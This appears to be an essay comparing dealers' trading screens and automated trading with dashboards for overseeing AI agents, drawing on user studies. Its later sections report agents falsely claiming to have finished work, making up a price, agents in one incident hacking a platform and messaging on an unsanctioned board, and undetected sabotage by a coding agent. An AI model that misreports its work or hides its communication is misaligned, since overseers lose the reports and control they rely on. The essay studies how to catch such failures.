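The delay matters a lot to Dealer A, who bought the company bond at 98.45. If the trade appears on the tape within minutes, Dealer B learns that it lost by only 0.05. Dealers B to E can also recognise the trade, even without a name, because they know the bond, the amount and the time. Anyone A offers the bonds to at 98.60 will know that somebody has just paid 98.45. If the trade appears four weeks later, A has probably sold the bonds, but the price is much less useful to everyone else. If the bond's yield had risen by 0.2 percentage points in the meantime, the bond would be worth about 0.7 less per 100.

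If a bond trades once a month, even a price reported immediately is soon out of date, and dealers will go back to the yield curve and similar bonds. The tape also leaves out requests that don't lead to a trade. If the fund had rejected all five bids, five dealers would have known that somebody wanted to sell five million, but the tape would not have shown it.

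## What can a dealer see once programs do most of the trading?

Dealers watch a summary that software produces from market data, while trading programs process that data directly. A program may process thousands of new prices in the minutes before a trade report reaches the bond tape, though that delay is short enough for an investor checking a dealer's quote. Many dealers now also have to watch their own programs, whose orders, positions and limits take up part of the screen.

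### Cables, feeds and mirrors

In *How Algorithms Interact*, MacKenzie (2019) explains where trading programs get their information about the market. He conducted 185 interviews, mostly in Chicago and New York, with high-frequency traders, exchange staff and others involved in automated trading. Many of the programs they described run in no more than about fifteen data centres worldwide, including a former printworks in Chicago and a building in Slough, west of London. Trading firms pay exchanges to let them put their servers close to the exchange's own.

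A program's bid travels along roughly 100 metres of cable to the exchange's matching engine, the software that pairs bids with offers. The engine updates the order book, and another server sends subscribers an anonymous message about the change. Each firm's server uses these messages to build its own copy of the order book, which MacKenzie calls a "mirror". The order book on a trader's screen is usually the same kind of file, laid out for a person to read.

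The trader and the program may therefore start with the same information, but the program can respond to each message as it arrives. The trader has to wait for software to turn the messages into prices and totals and for a monitor to display them, and then has to read them and move a hand to respond.

The cable causes very little of the delay. Light in a glass fibre covers 100 metres in about half a millionth of a second, and could get from Slough to a desk in Zurich in about four thousandths of a second. Most people need around a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a simple signal they are expecting. In that time, light in a fibre could travel 50,000 kilometres, more than once around the world. A human dealer therefore loses almost nothing by sitting in another country, but for some programs the length of the cable matters a great deal. When prices move, programs that have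 posted bids and offers try to cancel them before other programs can trade on them, and MacKenzie writes in the online magazine Berfrois that billionths of a second can decide which program acts first.

MacKenzie's evidence is strongest for shares and futures, though he describes electronic trading in currencies and US Treasury bonds as similar in form. He notes an exception on some currency and bond venues, where programs post the prices and other participants, generally people, can only accept them. A dealer on these venues has no common order book to look at.

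### Fifty changes between two pictures

Even programs don't always receive every price change. BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) describes how often the two main interdealer currency venues updated their prices. EBS sent a new snapshot every 5 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to customers who traded enough. Its rival, by then called Refinitiv, had recently launched a 5-millisecond feed, after its fastest had sent a snapshot every 25 milliseconds.

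A common office monitor redraws its picture 60 times a second, or about every 17 milliseconds. In a hypothetical busy moment, traders and their programs change the order book for euros against dollars 3,000 times a second.

| How the order book reaches the observer | Time between updates | Changes in between |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots from the faster feed | 5 milliseconds | 15 |
| Pictures on the monitor | 17 milliseconds | 50 |
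| Snapshots from the slower feed | 25 milliseconds | 75 |
| A price panel that updates four times a second | 250 milliseconds | 750 |

The last row assumes that the designer has slowed the display, because nobody can read digits that change 60 times a second. A change may then wait up to a quarter of a second to appear. The dealer needs another quarter of a second to click, and so may be responding to an order book that is up to 1,500 changes out of date.

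Most of those changes may not matter. If they only involve small orders far from the best price, the dealer can still trade at the price on the screen. The monitor redraws often enough to show every snapshot from the slower feed, so with that feed the limit is how quickly the dealer's eye can follow.

Sometimes, though, the changes missing from the screen contain useful information. Suppose the best offer is 1.1702 dollars when the monitor refreshes. Three milliseconds later, somebody buys everything on offer at that price, and the best offer becomes 1.1704. After another six milliseconds, new sellers appear at 1.1702. The next refresh shows 1.1702 again, so the dealer sees no change. A program on the 5-millisecond feed receives one snapshot with the higher price, so it can detect both the large purchase and the sellers' almost immediate return. The dealer might notice the venue's indicator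 of completed deals flash, but would not see how quickly the offers returned.

Last look, in which a bank's program decides whether to go through with a client's trade, shows the same difference in speed. Some venues have let these programs take as long as a second, which MacKenzie calls "an eternity" in high-frequency trading. The client notices a short pause between a click and a confirmation, during which the bank's program could compare 200 EBS snapshots.

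### If the screens went black

Knorr Cetina discussed the arrival of such programs in a 2016 essay, *What if the Screens Went Black? The Coming of Software Agents*. A software agent is a program that acts on somebody's behalf. According to the abstract, the colours and blinking information of trading screens attract attention and project urgency, speed and power, and people nearby feel the screens' "heat" and want to be players in the game.

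These features attract people, but a program has no use for colour or a blinking headline. Knorr Cetina had described scopic systems as projecting a market onto screens for people who respond to what they see. The essay's title therefore raises a good question about the theory, which is whether the display still holds the market together if some participants need no screen.

If only the monitors fail, programs still receive the data feed and can keep trading while the dealers see nothing. If the feed itself fails, many programs stop receiving market prices too. The BIS notes that most execution programs use prices from the main interdealer venues as their reference, and that some may stop working if those prices are shut off. This suggests that the shared feed, which people access through screens, is the part of the scopic system that programs cannot do without.

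MacKenzie's paper develops an idea from a 2013 talk by Knorr Cetina, "the interaction order of algorithms". Goffman, the sociologist whose work she drew on for her idea of the synthetic situation, used "interaction order" for face-to-face dealings between people. MacKenzie uses it for the effects trading programs have on one another, usually through the order book. For example, one program adds an offer, a second reads it and cancels a bid, and a third reads the cancellation.

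This is the feedback loop that Knorr Cetina saw among currency dealers, but it works without anybody looking. MacKenzie considers it consistent with her work, since both people and programs use a representation of the whole market and change it by trading. Commenting on a workshop presentation of the paper, Knorr Cetina said the idea had "a certain phenomenological adequacy", roughly that it fits how these interactions appear. She was approving a description, which doesn't commit her to the view that a scopic system can do without screens.

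One reason to resist the parallel is that Schutz's two people watching a bird each know that the other sees it, while trading programs, according to MacKenzie, have no self-consciousness as far as anyone knows. He also notes that saying programs "observe" the order book is his own wording, not that of the people he interviewed. The programs' designers do know that other firms read the same feed, and they write their programs to allow for it. The mutual awareness that Knorr Cetina found among dealers may therefore have moved to the people who write the code, who think about their rivals days or months before the programs interact.

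### What the totals hide

Traders still try to work out who is behind the numbers. In research that MacKenzie cites, Preda found that some people trading at home sorted their unseen opponents into individuals, institutions and robots, and sometimes talked aloud to them, calling them "guys" and "dudes".

The programs also make inferences, often simple ones. According to MacKenzie's interviewees, many programs predict the next price by counting bids and offers, giving more weight to those close to the best price. In an invented example, the best three bids are for 5, 8 and 4 million euros, and the best three offers are for 5, 20 and 40 million. A dealer shown only the best bid and offer sees 5 million on each side. A program that weights the three levels at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 gets 10 million for the bids and 25 million for the offers, and predicts that the price will fall.

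The offer of 40 million could come from a spoofer. One interviewee had programmed his firm's software to give a single large order less weight than several small ones of the same total size. If the program ignored the 40 million, its figure for the offers would drop to 15 million and its forecast would be much less certain. A dealer with a deeper display could do the same calculation, but the order book would almost certainly change before they finished.

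Other clues lie in the order of events, which traders can't see from the total number of contracts at a price. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, a trader who increases an existing order loses its place in the queue. Another interviewee's firm noticed somebody doing this, in some cases repeatedly, with orders at the best price. A genuine trader would normally want to stay near the front. The firm concluded that the orders were spoofs, because an order at the back of the queue is less likely to trade before its owner cancels it. If such an order grows from 50 contracts to 51, a trader watching the total at that price sees it rise by only one contract. When MacKenzie wrote, no authority had ruled on whether the firm was right.

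A display can also make the market look less liquid than it is. In interviews for the BIS, several market participants said that the amounts visible in public order books had shrunk, partly because programs now split large orders into small ones and post them one after another. Some argued that these amounts matter less than how fast new orders replace those that have traded.

Two venues might have the same best offer price but refill at different speeds. The first shows 20 million euros for sale and takes ten seconds to refill after someone buys it all. The second shows 5 million and takes one second. A dealer who wants 30 million and buys whatever is available gets 20 million immediately on the first venue and waits ten seconds for the rest. On the second, the dealer has all 30 million after five seconds, as long as the price holds. A snapshot would show four times as much for sale on the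 first venue, but not how quickly either one refills.

The BIS concludes that people who monitor the market may need new measures of this refilling. Such measures would also help dealers, but they would describe only the recent past. When sterling fell in October 2016, many pricing programs stopped quoting, and a venue's refill rate from a minute earlier would have been of little use to dealers.

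Dealers also get incomplete information about what has traded. In 2020 the main interdealer venues showed in real time whether a deal was a purchase or a sale, but typically gave detailed volumes only at the end of the day, though one EBS feed supplied them almost at once.

### An order that runs for an hour

A client who uses an execution algorithm gives up a firm price for the chance of a better one. The algorithm splits a large order into small ones and trades them over time, often on many venues. The BIS estimated in 2020 that such algorithms handled 10 to 20 per cent of spot currency trading, or roughly 200 to 400 billion dollars a day.

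When a client asks a dealer for a price, the dealer quotes a single price for the whole amount and takes on the risk that the market will move. With an execution algorithm, the client keeps that risk and learns the average price only when the order is finished.

The BIS gives the example of a program that sells 60 million dollars for yen over an hour, at about a million a minute. Suppose it has sold 30 million after half an hour, at an average of 108.50 yen, and the dollar now stands at 108.30. If the rest sells at that price, the overall average will be 108.40. If the dollar keeps falling and the rest sells at an average of 108.10, the overall average will be 108.30 and the client will receive six million yen less. The screen shows exactly what the first half sold for, but it can't show what price the rest will bring.

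| Stage | What the client can see | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Market conditions, and the programs and settings on offer | The average price |
| During | How much has traded and whether it is on schedule | The price of the rest |
| After | The average price and how it compares with a benchmark | What the price would have been without the order |

A program's progress can be hard to interpret. Twenty minutes into the order, the client might expect the program to have sold 20 million dollars when it has sold only 14 million. Early programs traded equal amounts at regular intervals, and other traders learned to recognise the pattern, so later ones vary the timing. Many are also allowed to fall behind or run ahead of schedule to get a better price. The program could therefore be waiting as designed, have found few buyers, or be faulty. The display would show "23 per cent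 complete" in all three cases. If it also showed how far the program was allowed to stray from its schedule, the client could at least see whether a shortfall of six million was within that limit.

The client also can't see how much of the dollar's fall their own selling caused. A slower program might have done better if the program's sales pushed the price down, but it would have done worse if the price was falling anyway. BIS explains that execution algorithms both react to the market and affect it, so it takes many orders in similar conditions to separate the two. Providers don't necessarily disclose much about why a program sent orders to one venue rather than another, or whether the provider had a financial incentive to send them there.

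Dealers on the other side of these trades see even less. The head of a business that supplied execution algorithms for shares told MacKenzie that his job was to make sure nobody could work out what his clients were doing. A currency dealer in Zurich in 1996 might have heard that a client had 60 million dollars to sell, but a dealer who trades against the same order today may see a few sales of a million dollars each, with nothing to connect them.

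Providers disagreed about how much to show clients. Some supplied dashboards that showed market conditions during the order and let clients change the program's speed or venues partway through. Some also sent an alert when conditions changed significantly, so the client could speed up, pause or stop the order. Others were moving toward giving clients less information and control. One was considering a single program for which the client would choose only a broad objective, such as the size and urgency of the trade, and leave everything else to the provider. Clients would have less to understand, but also fewer ways to notice that the program was responding badly to the market.

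Central banks were among the more careful users. Five of the fifteen that the BIS surveyed used execution algorithms. All five had people watching the orders, and most set limits, mainly on price. They did not use the algorithms outside their main trading hours.

### Limits that act before the dealer does

Watching a screen helps only when trouble develops slowly enough for someone to respond. In March 2020, as the pandemic upset markets, some of the more adaptive execution algorithms could not adjust quickly to the new conditions. People had to retune them by hand, but they could see and correct the problem in the ordinary course of work.

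A fast fault is different because a dealer may not be able to react in time. A mistake in a program's code might make it buy a million euros every ten milliseconds. If a very alert dealer presses a stop button two seconds later, the program has already bought 200 million. If the bank has set the program a limit of 20 million, it stops after a fifth of a second, and the dealer probably sees only that it has stopped and that the bank owns 20 million euros.

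Banks and their clients therefore have to make the important decisions beforehand. BIS lists limits on order size, the range of acceptable prices and a program's share of trading, as well as "kill switches" that halt a program automatically. Spot currency trading had no market-wide halt, so each firm depended on its own. It is then useful for the dealer's screen to show how close each program is to its limits and which limit has just stopped it.

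The reason for a program's action is not always obvious, because programs at the same firm can affect one another. MacKenzie reports that firms normally limit their total risk, so if one program has built up a large holding, another may be unable to add to it. Firms also use software to prevent their programs from trading with each other, and it may cancel one program's offer because another is trying to buy at that price. A dealer watching only the first program sees its order disappear for no apparent reason.

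Even the people who write a program may be wrong about what it does. One of MacKenzie's interviewees warned that someone could honestly say their algorithms were doing one thing "when in fact they're doing something else", because they were measuring it badly. MacKenzie himself could see none of the programs' trading going on around him when he visited the Chicago data centre. His account of how the programs interact rests on what people told him and on documents and regulators' cases.

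In *Distributed seeing* (2021), a study of automated trading, Willems and Hafermalz argue that algorithms bring new ways of seeing into a workplace and that people have to align these. They describe the result as patchworked and in need of mending. This fits the dealer with the vanished offer, who may have to ask a colleague at the risk desk or the programmer what happened because no single screen shows it.

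Machine learning could make such answers harder to get. In 2020, BIS found that firms used it in execution algorithms mostly "offline", to tune a program's settings before it traded. When used during live trading, it often chose from a limited set of options, such as waiting for a better price or trading at once. BIS suggested that firms held back because they found its decisions hard to explain and reproduce. MacKenzie's interviewees also reported rather limited use of it to predict prices. Both accounts are old by the standards of AI and describe trading firms' early use of machine learning rather than their current use.

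The difficulty BIS identified affects what a screen can show. When a simple rule stops a program from buying, the screen can show the rule, such as not buying above 1.1710. When a learned model stops buying, the screen can show the prices it received and the decision it produced, but these may not help a dealer tell whether the model responded to a real change in the market or to conditions missing from its training data.

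## What does this imply for dashboards used to oversee AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents often face the same problem as a dealer whose trading program stops buying without explanation. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and with limited human direction. It may write code or search websites for hours while a supervisor follows its work on a dashboard and decides whether to intervene. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. They had built "makeshift control rooms" from terminal windows and side panels, often spread over extra monitors. Ten could see every agent at a glance, much like a dealer with five screens, but still missed agents that had stopped to ask a question.

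### Five inferences from the dealing room

Dealers' use of screens suggests five claims about oversight dashboards. Each is an inference until someone tests it on people who oversee agents.

| What happened among dealers | What may happen with a dashboard |
|---|---|
| Dealers set their prices by the ones displayed, although many trades never reached their screens | Overseers respond to the display, not to the agents' activity |
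| Banks posted their own prices on Monitor and sometimes let them go out of date | Agents' own reports feed the display, including their errors |
| Merger traders took comfort from a price that reflected their shared mistake | A shared display makes overseers err together |
| No screen added up the stop-loss orders waiting below the price of sterling | Overseers don't see activity that nobody logs |
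| Dealers overheard trades before any screen displayed them | Colleagues' talk and other side channels supply signals that the dashboard lacks |

Recent user studies give some direct evidence that overseers rely on the display and that agents' reports can mislead them. Participants in these studies worked alone, so claims about joint errors and the role of talk between colleagues are still inferences.

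### What the user studies measured

Only some of the studies counted errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays for Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people checked a coding agent's work. After their interviews, Long and colleagues tested a dashboard called ParallelPilot. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) timed people as they looked up facts in agents' records.

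| Study | People and task | Display | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 people judging a web agent's answers | Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 | 14 |
| | | Text with citations | 12 | 11 |
| | | List of requirements and assumptions | 15 | 8 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 other people, similar task | Ordinary record of the agent's steps | 13 | 11 |
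| | | The record, linked to requirements and assumptions | 13 | 11 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people checking code with hidden faults | Automated checks, all passed | 28 | 43 |
| Long and colleagues | 16 developers directing several coding agents | Ordinary coding tools or ParallelPilot | Not measured | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 people answering questions about agents' records | Hermes Dashboard or AgentGUI | Not measured | Not measured |

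The counts for Magentic-UI are calculated from the paper's percentages and average ratings. The second study used different tasks for each display, so the list of requirements may have done best because its tasks were easier.

The third study was a fairer comparison. Its redesigned display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant step. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, but participants caught the same number of wrong answers as with the ordinary record. The gain came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected when using the ordinary record. Participants found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. These averages are based on only 11 missed errors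 per display, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues' participants took 90 seconds on average to answer questions with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the older dashboard. Accuracy was 93 per cent with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the older dashboard, partly because one person scored only 50 per cent with the latter. Participants knew from the questions what to look for, such as how long the agent had spent on a step, but an overseer has to think of the question first.

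With ParallelPilot, developers completed an average of 5.7 out of six coding jobs in a session, compared with 4.2 without it. They also ran about one more agent at once at their peak, but their sense of control did not improve significantly. Long and colleagues did not ask them to review the code, so it is unclear how many faults the extra work contained.

### Checks that passed

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant had Magentic-UI add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. In another task, the agent had to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the runs, it could not find the youth price and made one up, and only three of the six participants noticed.

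Dissanayake and colleagues tested this kind of reliance more systematically. Each participant had an agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two contained a fault that the automated checks missed, and two contained a fault that made the checks fail. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants left in place 43 of the 71 faults that the checks missed. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

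In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than accept the passing checks, but in 23 of those they took only a general step, such as rerunning the supplied example. One function was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a 50 dollar charge and a 50 dollar refund would expose the fault, because the balance would be 50 dollars instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose it. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a fault but misread it.

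Participants readily recognised the faults that made the checks fail, which supports the claim that overseers respond to the display. But a failed check also came with a comment explaining the problem, so the study can't separate the effect of drawing attention to the fault from the effect of making it easier to understand.

Visible failures may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when they had checked a correct function in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the drop is only suggestive.

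### When agents report on themselves

A display can also be wrong because the agent's account of its work is wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out tasks, and identified 6,623 failures. In 679 of them, about a tenth, an agent had reported something it had not done. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

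People are more likely to post about unusual or annoying failures, so these figures don't measure how often agents make false reports. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate written examples of failures. The users thought the most serious types were also the hardest to notice. These are opinions about examples, but they suggest that users don't expect to catch the worst failures just by watching.

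Agents' reports reach dashboards in several ways. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes an automated research system whose dashboard has displayed an agent's own to-do list for an exchange-rate forecasting project. ParallelPilot uses a second AI model to summarize each agent's log in one line. The summary may include a failed test that appears in the log, but it can't include an event that the log leaves out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesign gave a requirement a green tick if the agent's record listed it as met, even when it wasn't. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to participants' misplaced confidence.

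### One row for fifty agents

An overseer with many agents has to rely on summaries. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an adult reads about five. If 50 agents each wrote 40 tokens a second without stopping, it would take about 400 people to read everything as it appeared.

Suppose a company has 50 agents replace an outdated function in its software. Each agent has 15 files to update, which makes 750 in all. After an hour, the dashboard displays this row:

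| Agents | Finished | Running | Waiting for an answer | Failed | Files updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 720 of 750 |

Agent 17 is one of the 46 that have finished. Like the agent in the Reddit post, it reported 15 updated files but changed only 14, so the true total is 719. Nobody would notice the difference in the row. What an overseer finds by looking more closely depends on where they look.

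| Where the overseer looks | What appears there about agent 17 |
|---|---|
| Summary row | Nothing specific, since it is one of 46 finished agents |
| The agent's card | A statement that it has updated all 15 files |
| The agent's full log | Edits to 14 files, followed by the same statement |
| The company's record of file changes | 14 changed files |

An overseer who opens five of the 46 finished agents' logs at random has about an 11 per cent chance of opening agent 17's. If the overseer then spots the problem as often as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed hidden faults, the overall chance of catching it is about 4 per cent. A missing file may be easier to spot than a fault in code, but the overall chance would still be at most about 11 per cent.

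A program could compare each agent's report with the record of file changes and flag agent 17 immediately. But it would miss the kind of fault in the Reddit case, where the software contained the function and never called it. If agent 17 had edited the fifteenth file but left the new function unused, the record would list 15 changed files. Only a test that depended on the function would expose the fault.

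The row would be just as uninformative if agent 17 had frozen on its ninth file, and the dashboard would still count the agent as running. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, warns that a crashed or frozen agent looks just like a slow one. If agents normally take four minutes per file, showing that agent 17 last finished one 28 minutes ago would reveal the problem.

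### What the log leaves out

Agents can also communicate through channels that a dashboard does not cover. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents used an unsanctioned shared message board. A dashboard that followed only their approved channels would not have shown those messages.

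Almost by definition, overseers can't see unlogged activity on a dashboard. The practical question is how often important events go unlogged. The Hugging Face incident is a serious example, but one incident isn't enough to show how often this happens.

Logs of actions also leave out what an agent failed to do. One Magentic-UI task was to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. In most of the failed runs, the agent did not scroll down to the relevant recipes. A list of its actions would have no entry for the part of the page it never read. Participants in the second study asked for displays that also showed what the agent had looked for but not found.

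### Two people with the same dashboard

A second overseer might catch what the first one misses, but only if they tend to miss different things. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 75 per cent of the hidden faults in one task and only 8 per cent in another. If a company's agents produced these two kinds of fault equally often, and two people checked each piece of code separately, each would miss 58.5 per cent of the faults on average.

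The two people would both miss the harder fault 85 per cent of the time and the easier one 6 per cent of the time, an average of 45 per cent. A manager who knew only the average miss rate of 58.5 per cent, and assumed the two people's misses were unrelated, would expect about 34 per cent. The manager would therefore overestimate how much the second person helps.

In this example, overseers make the same mistakes because some faults are harder for everyone to spot. A shared display might add to the problem, for example by showing both overseers the same green tick. To find out, researchers could give some pairs of overseers the same dashboard and other pairs two different ones, then compare how often both members of a pair miss the same error.

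There is similarly little evidence on side channels. In the aquarium task, Magentic-UI assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents could pay a different price. Two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption, one because they happened to be watching the browser at the right moment. A second view of the work can therefore help, but a colleague's remark might not, because colleagues could either warn an overseer about a problem or reassure them that a false report is fine.

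### Where the comparison breaks down

Dealers take part in the market they watch. When a dealer buys dollars, the purchase can change everyone's prices, and the dealer bears any gain or loss on the position. Some people who oversee AI agents are similarly involved in the work they watch. One developer in Long and colleagues' study, who ran five or six agents at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others give an agent a task and come back when it has finished.

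Overseers may also be unable to do the work they are checking, whereas dealers quote prices themselves all day. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17 per cent of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is plausible. One participant accepted code without understanding all of it because the tests had passed. A better display may not help someone who can't tell whether the code it shows is right.

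Dealers also have better reason to trust a dealable price than overseers have to trust an agent's status, because a dealer who quotes a bad price can lose money on it. The Zurich dealer who offered dollars at 1.4067 francs had to sell at that price when London accepted. If a bank offers dollars too cheaply, other dealers buy them until the offer is gone. An agent that falsely reports 15 updated files loses no money, and nobody automatically profits from correcting its log.

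An agent's status is more like an indicative price, except that a dealer who doubts an indicative price can ask the bank for a firm one. *AlphaLab*'s dashboard includes a chat panel where an overseer can ask whether there have been any errors, but if the answer comes from the same agent's account of its work, it is another unbacked report.

Dealers get feedback sooner than people who oversee AI agents. The Zurich bank calculated every spot trader's profit or loss at the end of the day, while a fault in billing software may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how they had done after the first three tasks. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Practice could explain some of this improvement, and participants' confidence did not match their results any better than before.

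Quick feedback isn't always informative, since a dealer can make a profit by luck. An overseer may wait longer but learn something more definite, such as whether the software subtracted a refund.

The most basic difference between a price and an agent's log is that a dealer who accepts a firm price has made a deal, while a line in a log is only a claim about something else, which an overseer can often check against a file, a test or a web page. Knorr Cetina's boldest idea, that the market does not exist apart from the screen, does not apply here, because agent 17's fifteenth file stays unchanged whatever the dashboard displays.

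This gives overseers an advantage over dealers, who have no official record of what a dollar should cost. But some tasks have no single correct answer. The aquarium's ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. In the recipe task, one of the same three noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

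Overseers can also often take more time than dealers. A dealer has seconds to answer a request while the market keeps moving. An overseer can usually pause an agent and read its log, and AgentGUI can save an agent's history and files and restore them later. Designers of oversight dashboards can therefore slow people down where a trading screen could not. However, if an action can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file, a pause helps only if it comes before the action.

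### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, with suitable interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

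These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, but one that only edits a company's website normally would not.

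The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors. A provider could supply a detailed log, a list of requirements and a stop button, and overseers might still miss nearly half of the wrong answers, as people did with both versions of Magentic-UI's display. The provider would need to test the display on people to know whether they could oversee the agent effectively.

### What to build

Testing overseers with planted errors has the strongest support, because confidence was a poor guide in both studies that measured it alongside errors. A company could add known faults to agents' work and count how many its overseers catch. Some of these faults should pass the automated checks, since those are the ones people missed.

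Good evidence also supports a single display that shows which agents have finished, failed or stopped to ask a question. Developers in Long and colleagues' study got more done with such a display and spent less effort keeping track of the agents. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants found errors faster when the display linked a summary to the underlying steps. Neither study found that people caught more errors.

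Dashboards should show known failures clearly and explain them, though a warning alone may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

Other choices follow from the evidence less directly, and nobody in these studies tested whether they help overseers catch more errors.

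| Design choice | Why it might help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare agents' reports with file changes and test results | It would expose agent 17's missing file | A changed file may still be wrong |
| List the requirements that no check has covered | People often tested the wrong thing | A long list may go unread |
| Show the time since each agent last made progress | A frozen agent looks like a slow one | Some tasks have long quiet periods |
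| State which channels the dashboard does not cover | Agents may communicate elsewhere | Nobody can list a channel they don't know about |
| Give two overseers different views and have them judge separately | They may miss different errors | It takes more staff time |

Zhao and colleagues tested automatic checking without a human overseer. An AI "manager" compared agents' records and files with their instructions and sent the agents back to finish incomplete work. With one small model, the completion rate rose from 44 to 78 per cent after one check. The scoring program tested only whether 15 required files were present, so the result is evidence that automatic checks can find missing work, but not that they can judge the quality of work.
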